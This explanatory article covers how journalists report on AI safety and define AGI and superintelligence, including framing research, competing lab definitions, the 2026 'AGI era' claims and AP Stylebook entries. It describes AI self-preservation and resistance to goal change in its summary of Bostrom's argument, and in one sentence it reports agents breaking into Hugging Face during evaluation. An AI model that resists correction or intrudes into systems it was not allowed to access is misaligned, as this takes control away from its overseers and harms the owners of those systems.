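# News coverage of AI safety and the terms AGI and superintelligence

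## AI safety, AGI and superintelligence as news subjects

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, including harm that could follow if people lost control of them. News organisations now cover this once specialist concern as a general subject, and their reporters have to explain two contested terms to readers unfamiliar with the field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, although researchers have never agreed on a definition. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field.

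Readers rely on these explanations more than they would on most subjects. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) point out in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* that coverage influences opinion especially when a technology is new and ordinary people have little personal experience of it. Many people have used a chatbot, but nobody has experience of a superintelligence, so most of what people think about one comes from journalism, fiction and the companies that hope to build it.

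### The worry behind the words

Alignment is the effort within AI safety to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization. Much of AI safety concerns smaller risks, such as a model helping a criminal write malicious software, but existential risk made the field widely known, and the argument that AI poses such a risk is easy to misstate.

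The best-known version of the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely admiring review, sets out the steps. First, intelligence and goals are separate, so an agent as clever as Einstein could, without contradiction, want only to count blades of grass. Second, some intermediate aims help with almost any goal. The agent will count more grass if it stays switched on, acquires resources and keeps anyone from changing its goal. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal is therefore dangerous by default, even without malice or consciousness, because it does what its makers asked for rather than what they wish they had asked for. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI told to keep people "safe and happy", which might seal everyone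 in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

Brundage also reports doubts about how fast and how far machine intelligence could grow. The economist Robin Hanson saw no plausible way for one project to race ahead of the rest of the world, since intelligence consists of many separate skills and there is no single place to improve it. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that more funding reliably speeds up a technology. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested that machines might hit a wall of complexity at roughly the human level. These objections are mostly not about badly specified goals, and a news story that confuses the two issues will misinform its readers about what the experts dispute.

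### Where the two terms came from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word's current use. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early, but he made the good outcome conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to control it.

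*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) supplied the definition that most later writers borrow: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill, so a program that beats every human only at chess, or even only at mathematics, does not qualify. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify either, because neither is a single intellect; you cannot hold a conversation with "the scientific community", for example. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence would run on and whether it would have experiences. In September 2026, the US government adopted a similar term, "Super Intelligence", capitalised and in two words, as its name for everything federal law calls artificial intelligence.

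The earliest known use of the term AGI is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud used it for machines that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in almost any industrial or military job. The test was whether a system could do practical tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, whether or not it was conscious.

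Hardly anyone noticed the term in Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes how it came back separately. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which they knew would annoy people. Goertzel emailed friends to ask for a better name, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". The rival phrase "strong AI" was a problem because its opposite, "weak AI", insulted everyone else's work, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, and never thought the new name was very good. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a completely clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

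The term AGI is still loosely defined. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* lists open disputes over whether a general system needs a body, whether it must learn from as few examples as a person does, and whether the ability to replace workers is the right test. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that some computer scientists have argued that language models have already achieved AGI. A reporter who writes that a company is "close to AGI" is therefore taking a side in these disputes, perhaps without knowing it.

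### How the subject reached general news

Bostrom's book first brought the subject wide attention. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it, and Musk gave $10 million for safety research. In Brundage's view, op-ed writers often responded by attacking a claim that nobody had made. They pointed to the limits of the AI of the day, but Bostrom had allowed that highly intelligent systems might be decades away and argued that the safety problem was hard enough to start on at once. One of the pieces Brundage cites, from Business Insider in January 2015, offered seven reasons why Musk was wrong to believe that "Intelligent Robots Will One Day Kill Us All", though Bostrom's superintelligence needs no body. Magazines gave the ideas more space. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, explained the intelligence explosion at length and quoted the line that "we humans are like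 small children playing with a bomb".

For several years after that, AI safety remained an occasional topic, until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the technology, as the writing coach Chip Scanlan put it in Nieman Storyboard, seized the public's attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published an open letter calling for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a second open letter, a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, whose doubts Popular Science had reported in 2015 under the headline "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better", signed both.

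Some signatories of the May statement had products to sell. *Are you feeling it?*, an MIT Technology Review essay of October 2025, notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it, and sets their warnings beside their promises of abundance and "maximum human flourishing". This has been awkward for reporters ever since, because an executive who says that AI might kill everyone is both an expert and an interested party and, on a cynical reading, is advertising the product's power.

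Both terms made headlines in October 2025. *The Man Who Invented AGI*, a Wired article excerpted by the aggregator Briefly, described AGI as the driver of that week's news, chiefly because a deal between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on what would happen if OpenAI achieved it. The same month, the Future of Life Institute published a new statement whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Reporters mostly covered forecasts and the people who made them until the incidents of 2026, which gave them specific events with victims to report. In one of these incidents, in July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

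### Frames and agendas

The Business Insider piece and the New Yorker profile differ in what communication scholars call framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave a definition that researchers still use: to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a certain view of the matter. Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can make a fact more salient by putting it first, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol, and less salient by leaving it out. A full frame contains a problem definition, a cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy, though many texts include only some of these.

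Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky also described the same options in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying for certain under the first programme and a two-thirds chance of all 600 dying under the second. Only 22% then chose the certain option.

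For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 researchers and theorists in 2012 and 2013. They asked them to suppose that machines could one day do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and to estimate how that would turn out for humanity. On average, respondents gave a 24% chance to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to roughly neutral, 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

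| The writer's job | Under a danger frame | Under a progress frame |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | Experts see almost a one-in-three chance that AI turns out badly | Experts think AI more likely to help than to harm, but public fear may hold it back |
| Name the cause | Laboratories build faster than anyone learns to control the result | Science fiction and alarming headlines |
| Pass judgement | It is reckless to gamble with other people's lives | It is wrong to delay cures and wealth |
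| Recommend a remedy | Slow down and regulate | Fund the research and keep the rules light |

Both stories can quote the survey accurately. A careful reader of either would still come away with half of it.

*Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) argues that many studies use the word "frame" for what is really a difference in content, and that the idea explains nothing if every change of subject counts as a frame. The two invented stories are open to that objection, since they contain different facts and arguments. A purer comparison would give one reader "a 31% chance that the outcome is bad" and another "a 69% chance that it is neutral or good".

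Agenda-setting is a different effect, and it occurs even if every story is neutral. When news media give an issue more space and better placement, audiences come to think it more important. Scheufele and Tewksbury describe the difference as "whether we think about an issue and how we think about it". If every outlet ran either story from the table on its front page for a week, readers of either version would probably rank AI higher among the country's problems, but the two groups would disagree about what to do.

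A single term can also carry a frame. Entman takes the example of "affirmative action" from the sociologist William Gamson. Once such a term is widely used, a speaker who uses another one risks losing credibility or confusing people. "AI safety" has some of the same effect, since few people will argue for the opposite. But a frame may not affect readers, who bring their own ideas, and Entman warns that finding one in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. Scheufele and Tewksbury add that a frame fails when it relies on a concept the audience lacks and the story does not supply. For example, someone who has never heard of alignment will not understand an article that treats a chatbot's lie as an alignment failure unless it explains the concept.

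### From document to headline

Most AI safety stories begin with a document, such as a research paper, a company announcement or an open letter, or with a source who wants to talk. A press officer or the researchers write a summary of the document. A reporter reads the summary, and may also read the document, then calls people and writes a draft. An editor cuts the draft and asks questions. Often someone else writes the headline, and another person may shorten it for a phone alert.

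Scheufele and Tewksbury use the term "frame building" for the efforts of interest groups, policymakers and journalists to shape how a story looks before it reaches readers. They stress that reporters also need frames to explain a complicated subject in limited space, and simplifying in this way is different from spin. Entman is more critical of reporters. He argues that they can follow the usual rules of objectivity and still pass on the most skilful source's frame, because a few opposing facts scattered through an article, or a sceptic quoted near the end, do not amount to a rival interpretation.

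Technical terms can shift at any of these stages, including the first. Müller and Bostrom kept "artificial general intelligence" out of their questionnaire because the phrase might associate the survey with one camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was that, within 30 years of such a machine, another would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was 75%. In their abstract, they reported this as an expectation that systems "will move on to superintelligence in less than 30 years". This wording turns a probability into a forecast and replaces "most professions" with "superintelligence", a word that Bostrom's 2014 book reserves for an intellect superior in "virtually all domains of interest".

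A reporter working from the survey's abstract would want a more familiar term than "high-level machine intelligence", and the handiest is AGI, which the researchers had avoided. An editor short of space might cut the detail about who answered, leaving the headline writer with "experts", "superintelligence" and a number. That detail matters because 72 of the 170 responses came from people at two AGI conferences, who on average put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24%, while the 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI authors put it at 8%.

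Time and knowledge help reporters cover AI. Scanlan recounts that Joshua Rothman worked through a deep learning textbook and took an online linear algebra course before interviewing the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for a 10,000-word New Yorker profile in 2023. A reporter with an afternoon to cover a new safety report cannot do that and will depend much more on its summary.

### What each kind of evidence can show

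Documents such as style guides and government orders show what rules an organisation set, but one has to look at the published work to see whether anyone followed them.

Content analysis is the systematic coding of many texts by fixed rules. Allaham and colleagues began with links to about 1.2 million English-language articles on AI and narrowed them to those from national news outlets with usable ratings of political bias. They could retrieve the text of only 42,853, roughly a quarter of what remained, mainly because of paywalls and dead pages. After checking a language model against 300 articles that one researcher had labelled by hand, they used it to pick out the articles that described effects of AI. Such a study can show what a large set of outlets printed, but not how readers interpreted it. The missing articles may matter if paywalled papers cover AI differently. Entman also distrusts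 simple counts of positive and negative statements, because they give a line in the headline the same weight as a line near the end.

Interviews can reveal reasons for word choices that published text does not show, though people do not always know or admit those reasons. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used both computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found recurring disputes over whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and over whether to slow its development or speed it up.

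Surveys record what people believe at a given moment. If heavy readers of AI news are more afraid, the news may have frightened them, or frightened people may read more of it. The public can also influence the press. Scheufele and Tewksbury cite work by Zhou and Moy in which the public's own framing of an issue substantially shaped the coverage. Only an experiment can separate these possibilities, by assigning readers at random to different versions of a text and comparing their answers. Experiments are artificial, though, because participants read one short passage at a researcher's request, often without seeing a competing version, and answer questions minutes later.

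## How news explainers define AGI and superintelligence

Explainers of AGI tend to open with a rough definition, followed by a note that experts dispute it. Both the definitions and the disputes vary between explainers. An early example is the Associated Press's *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence* (O'Brien, 2024). Scientific American published its article on the "finish line" for AGI the same year, and Bloomberg Law's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) followed in October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Later that month, Scientific American published George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, and Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, published *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

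| Explainer | Working definition of AGI | Who speaks | Is the definition disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien, April 2024 | Machines "as broadly smart as humans", or at least able to do many things as well as people | The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Pei Wang of Temple University and other academics | Yes. Hinton calls AGI "a serious, though ill-defined, concept" |
| Scientific American, 2024 | A machine that equals or surpasses humans in intelligence | Computer scientists, psychologists and a Google DeepMind researcher | Yes, and the dispute is the article's subject |
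| Bloomberg Law, October 2025 | "A more powerful technology" than better AI, in the paragraphs before the paywall | Nobody before the paywall | Not before the paywall |
| Musser, September 2026 | None of its own, since the meaning "has slipped" | The AGI pioneers Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google | Yes |
| Information Age, September 2026 | An AI system "equally as intelligent as humans" | The Australian academics Toby Walsh and Rebecca Johnson | Yes |

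The second half of O'Brien's definition is much easier to meet than the first. Chatbots could already do many things as well as people in April 2024. Hinton told O'Brien that twenty years earlier, people would happily have agreed that a system like GPT-4 had general intelligence comparable to a human's. Hinton's own definition is stricter and requires AI to be at least as good as people at "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do".

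The choice of people to quote changes what the argument is about. In 2024 Scientific American gave much of its space to psychologists who doubt that general intelligence exists. Alison Gopnik, for example, argued that mental abilities can work against each other, because what makes young children quick and flexible learners also makes them poor long-term planners. Musser quoted people who build AI, and they disagreed about which abilities a machine still needs. Agüera y Arcas thinks that AGI arrived when machines mastered language. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet first. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

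The free part of the Bloomberg explainer describes AGI as a once-fringe idea that is now a "rallying cry" for the leading laboratories and guides their research and marketing, but it does not define the term. People who read only that part may take their idea of AGI from films. In the Bloomberg opinion column *When Will AI Be Smarter Than Humans?*, Lichfield (2025) guesses that the term makes most people think of the AI love interest in *Her* or of Skynet in *The Terminator*.

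Explainers say less about superintelligence, and they don't always follow Bostrom's stricter definition. Hinton told O'Brien that he uses the word "for AGIs that are better than humans", which could cover a system that is only slightly better. Musser reports that people also confuse the terms by saying "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or a machine with a soul. Musser separates two scales that this usage merges, breadth (how many kinds of task a system can attempt) and level (how well it does them). A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely write a coherent sentence.

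### The definitions that sources supply

Reporters mostly borrow their definitions, most readily from OpenAI. The company's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026) used this wording in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* to explain to VentureBeat's readers what OpenAI believed it was close to achieving. Someone has to decide what counts as valuable work and how much of it makes up "most", so the definition is harder to measure than it sounds. Johnson told Information Age that those decisions depend on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and asked why economic value should set the threshold for intelligence. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", to which Johnson replied, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

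For several years the term also had legal force. As O'Brien explained in 2024, OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft, its biggest partner, had commercial rights only to "pre-AGI technology". Declaring AGI would have cut Microsoft off from that system. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes two further conditions: a threshold of $100 billion in profits, which leaked documents showed the companies had agreed on, and verification of any declaration by independent experts. The profit test measured commercial success rather than ability, so a limited product could have passed it by being popular enough.

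That arrangement has ended. On February 27, 2026, the two companies stated that their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, which it called a simplification. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the two statements on his blog and noted that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". He inferred that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. In September, Brockman confirmed that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks that Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes from The New Stack. Fletcher and Khan's May 2026 study can still mislead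 reporters, because it describes the contract as it stood before April.

Google DeepMind's short definition of AGI is AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". In 2023, its researcher Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed a more detailed scheme that sorts systems by breadth (narrow or general) and by performance, on six levels: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. An Emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and a Competent one does at least as well as the median skilled adult. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and Google's own Gemini as "emerging AGI". The scheme lets reporters describe how well a system performs and how broad its abilities are, instead of asking whether it is AGI. But Scientific American points out that the scheme does not specify which tasks to test, how many of them make a system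 general, or how to measure human performance for comparison.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues proposed a scored definition of AGI. They define it as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide mental ability into ten areas, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and memory. Each area counts for a tenth of the total score, and 100% means AGI. The area scores show where a system is weak, which a yes-or-no verdict cannot. The total is easy to misreport as a measure of progress towards AGI. A system that scores 90% is not necessarily nine-tenths of the way there, since the missing tenth may be the hardest part.

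*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to sort these definitions by whether a system must already do tasks or be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. Those tasks could be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. OpenAI's charter focuses on doing important human work, while the AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. The difference affects how to read a test result, because a developer can sometimes get a high score on a known task by using enough training data, and the score then reveals little about how the system would handle an unfamiliar task.

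### The companies' newer words

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been backing away from the term AGI for some time. In a 2024 interview, he said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and doubted that two people would agree even on the year it arrived. That year he also predicted that AGI would matter much less than people expected, according to a Science Friday broadcast explainer. By September 2026 he was calling it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reported, at about the time Brockman was announcing the AGI era.

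Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI. In the accompanying test, as Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Transformative AI will have arrived when agents can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. This is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, except that employers would make the judgement.

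The most common replacement is "superintelligence". In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's long-term goal was "building full general intelligence", and admitted that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. By September 2026 he was promising billions of people access to a "personal superintelligence". IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Rebrands AI as 'Superintelligence' Drawing Supervillain Climate Backlash* (2026) presented this as a change of label in its headline. So did Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, whose headline adds that "calling it that doesn't make it accurate".

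Microsoft also adopted the word "superintelligence". Dellinger (2026) reported in the Gizmodo article *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* that the company set out to show it could achieve superintelligence on its own after the April 2026 agreement loosened its ties to OpenAI. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, calls the goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and stays under their control. The adjectives "personal" and "humanist" describe whom a system would serve, not how capable it would be, which is the only thing Bostrom's definition covers. A reporter who repeats either phrase without explanation may leave readers thinking that the company has such a system or has solved how to control one.

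Some recent uses are closer to the older sense. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Their proposal treats superintelligence as something that comes in degrees and calls for caution. In *What comes after AGI?*, Google DeepMind scientist Genewein (2026) describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: bigger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among AI agents, and AI that improves itself. The coordination route may not fit Bostrom's definition, which covers only single intellects, because a million cooperating agents might be more like a company than a mind. None of these uses matches the US government's "Super Intelligence", which also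 covers ordinary AI.

### One system under eight definitions

Suppose a laboratory releases a system in late 2026 that proves conjectures that had been open for decades and finishes software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a full day. It has no body and does no physical work. Everyone accepts these facts, but is the system AGI?

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | It does no nursing, building or cooking, and mathematics and software are a small part of the other work that people get paid for |
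| The former OpenAI and Microsoft profit test | Not yet | It has not earned $100 billion |
| Google DeepMind's short definition | Perhaps | Physical work does not count, but the system must also do well at most other mental tasks |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | Yes, at least "Emerging", if it is as broad as a chatbot | ChatGPT already had that grade |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Only at 100% | A zero in one area, such as storing new memories, would hold the total to 90% |
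| Agüera y Arcas's view | Yes | Any system that has mastered language is general, including the chatbots of 2023 |
| Bach's view | No, if it learned from most of the internet | A truly intelligent system would need far less |
| The "coffee test" | No | It cannot walk into a stranger's house and make coffee |

Reporters could defend both "AGI is here: machine solves problems that defeated mathematicians for decades" and "Not AGI: record-breaking AI still can't make a cup of coffee" without getting a fact wrong. The system is not a superintelligence on Bostrom's definition, because mathematics and software are only two fields. But headline writers would be tempted to call it "superintelligent at mathematics", and a shorter headline would just say "superintelligent".

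The Astra launch produced nearly this result. Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might later look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. Several outlets reported the same briefing on September 3:

- Axios ran *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), which credits the company with Brockman's closing line. The article itself explains that he was giving a personal belief and leaving users to decide whether Astra qualified.
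- The Next Web ran *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), which names the speaker but makes the claim firmer than most of his remarks.
- Android Authority was the most careful. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported in the headline that one of the founders "thinks AGI is here", and near the top of the article that OpenAI "isn't officially calling Astra AGI".

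Four days later, Information Age reported in its headline that experts disagreed. Walsh was confident that Astra could be made to fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that Brockman gave no definition of AGI or threshold for it, and neither did Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had declared that "AGI has arrived". The society therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by exploring them, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the test, regards a near-perfect score as progress, not proof of AGI. The society also warned against combining the achievements of different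 systems. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had generated it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it.

### Why the disagreement persists

Part of the trouble is that one word has several meanings. The verdicts in the table differ even though nobody disputes what the system can do. Fletcher and Khan add that "human-level" is ambiguous too, since it could mean the best person at each task, an average person, one picked at random, or humanity as a whole. More evidence about the system won't resolve these ambiguities. A reporter can add a clause saying which definition the speaker is using, or that the speaker was asked and didn't answer.

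The definition of AGI has also changed over time, which is a separate problem from having several definitions at once. Scienceline (2026) conflates the two when it tells readers that AGI has no agreed definition, "making it a moving target". The accepted standard for AGI has shifted in both directions. Hinton complains that people raised it. Once chatbots could answer almost any question sensibly, he says, "people want to change the test". But Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection to the physical world when robots kept struggling with objects. AGI came to mean mental tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had expected a machine that could also "grease a car" and "have a fight". A story that compares an old forecast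 with a new system therefore needs to give the forecaster's wording, or it may wrongly credit the forecaster with predicting that system.

Money creates a third difficulty, which a clear, stable definition does not remove. The $100 billion threshold was precise, but it suited the companies that wrote it better than anyone trying to understand AI. While the old clause was in force, OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from a delay. Once the clause was gone, OpenAI could announce an "AGI era" without triggering anything in the contract. Siegler concluded that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term and saw no downside for the company in doing so. Huang also has a stake, because Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions of AGI vary mainly in ways that suit the finances of the organisations trying to build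 it, or the beliefs of fringe movements. Lichfield is milder, allowing that people who forecast AGI may believe what they say even though it is "at least partly hype" for investors.

A claim can be true even if the person making it has a stake in the answer. ARC Prize ran its own tests of Astra, so its results don't depend on Brockman's word. Companies also aren't the only interested parties. Goldfeder and three colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also handle tasks people can't do. They argue that this goal is a reason to pursue "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave. One of them, Yann LeCun, has promoted that line of research for years.

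### Whether to keep the term

Goldfeder and colleagues make the most thorough case for dropping "AGI". They argue that people are not general, and only seem so to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but an ordinary computer program easily beats him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. If people are specialists, a machine that matches them is a specialist too, and "general" is the wrong word for it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. On their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

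This dispute matters less to a newspaper than to a research field, because readers already understand "general" loosely, as in "general knowledge", and won't take it to mean every computable problem. Hanna and Bender's objection is more relevant to reporters, since they see the term as a vague promise of abundance that helps technology executives collect private and public money while avoiding accountability. Mitchell worries that names affect how people think. Some of the scientists at the 1956 workshop that launched the field wanted to call the field "complex information processing", and Scientific American's explainer suggests that a name like that might have made people slower to see machines as human or to fear an apocalypse.

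There are also good reasons to keep the term AGI. Breadth is different from level, and reporters need a word for a system that can attempt almost anything, as opposed to one that only plays chess. Wang, who helped to organise the first AGI conference in 2008, recalls that the "G" was a way of telling other researchers, "We want to build a thinking machine." Government strategies already refer to AGI, so the public needs to be able to read about it. The term can also help people hold companies to their stated goals. OpenAI has described its founding goal as building AGI that "benefits all of humanity". If reporters stop using the term because the company's chief executive dismisses it as irrelevant, it will be harder to ask whether OpenAI did what it set out to do.

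The case for dropping the term AGI is strongest when reporters write in their own voice. "The model finished a day's programming without help" is more informative than "the model is close to AGI", and it doesn't require an agreed definition. But when an executive declares that AGI has arrived, that is news, and the article has to use the term. It can still name the speaker, include the speaker's definition or note that none was given, and mention what the speaker's company stands to gain. To get all of that into a breaking story, editors need a rule that reporters can apply in a few minutes, such as the AP Stylebook's entry on AGI.

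## Style guides and advice on AI vocabulary

The AP Stylebook is the writing manual of the Associated Press, a news agency with worldwide reach. It first came out in 1953, and people in public relations, government and industry use it as well as journalists, the AP reporter Garance Burke told Hendrix and Rand (2023) in *Choosing Our Words Carefully*. A rule in the book can therefore affect a press release before any reporter sees it, but not every rule spreads as widely. *AP Style Rules to Remember in December and Early 2026* (2025), from the press release distributor PR Newswire, covers when to abbreviate "artificial intelligence" but leaves out the AP's warnings about developers' claims.

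The AP's advice on AI began in March 2023, when the Stylebook's editor, Paula Froke, announced an entry on ChatGPT that advised writers not to attribute human characteristics to it, according to Roush (2023), in *AP Stylebook changes related to business topics*. Burke led the work on a chapter on AI with ten key terms, which followed in August. According to Meir, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, the AP wanted coverage to explain how a system works, where people use it, how well it performs, whether anyone regulates it, who makes money from it and which communities it may harm. The AP also advised reporters not to quote company representatives on the power of their technology without checking their claims, and to avoid "focusing entirely on far-off futures" at the expense of present concerns.

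The AP's topical guide has ten entries: artificial intelligence, artificial general intelligence, algorithm, algorithmic bias, ChatGPT, face recognition, generative AI, large language models, machine learning and training data. Several discuss biased or uneven results. None covers alignment, existential risk or loss of control, so the guide helps reporters covering AI safety with general vocabulary but offers little on specialist terms.

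### The entry on AGI

The AP defines AGI as "an emerging branch of artificial intelligence that aims to build AI systems" that perform at least as well as people in a wide variety of tasks, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience. The entry presents the views of developers who expect broadly intelligent machines and of researchers who think human-level intelligence is a very long way off. The AP advises reporters to consider the motives of anyone who claims to have AGI and to "beware of so-called breakthroughs, because few things truly are".

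That last piece of advice is a sensible starting assumption, but it can't settle a particular case. Most products that companies call revolutionary are not, but in 2026 OpenAI's models solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The advice on motives has held up better, since it would have applied to the Astra launch, where the president of the company selling the model announced an "AGI era".

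The AP accepts "AI" in headlines and on second reference. It accepts "AGI" on second reference only in a direct quotation, and the reporter must then explain it. This is probably because "AGI" looks like a minor variant of "AI", and the AP stresses that the two terms are not synonyms. "Artificial general intelligence" takes up 31 characters, so a headline writer who can't use the abbreviation may settle for a shorter but worse term, such as "superhuman AI".

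The Stylebook's 58th edition came out in May 2026. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, lists three additions to the AI chapter:

- "AI agent" means a system "designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution". Writers should explain what the particular agent does.
- "AI slop" covers certain kinds of low-quality, mass-produced online content that people generate with AI.
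- "Vibe coding" is slang for using AI tools to help write or fix computer code. The AP prefers clearer language outside quotations.

Masthead's *New Associated Press Stylebook released* (2026) adds that the edition also updated existing AI entries. Neither account mentions a change to the AGI entry or a new entry for superintelligence, and superintelligence isn't among the ten entries in the topical guide. The AP sells the full chapter by subscription, so both points remain somewhat uncertain from its public announcements. A superintelligence entry would be useful because the AP's definition of AGI has no upper limit. A system that far exceeded the best human minds in every field would still count as AGI, since it would perform "even better than" people at a wide variety of tasks.

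### Other guides

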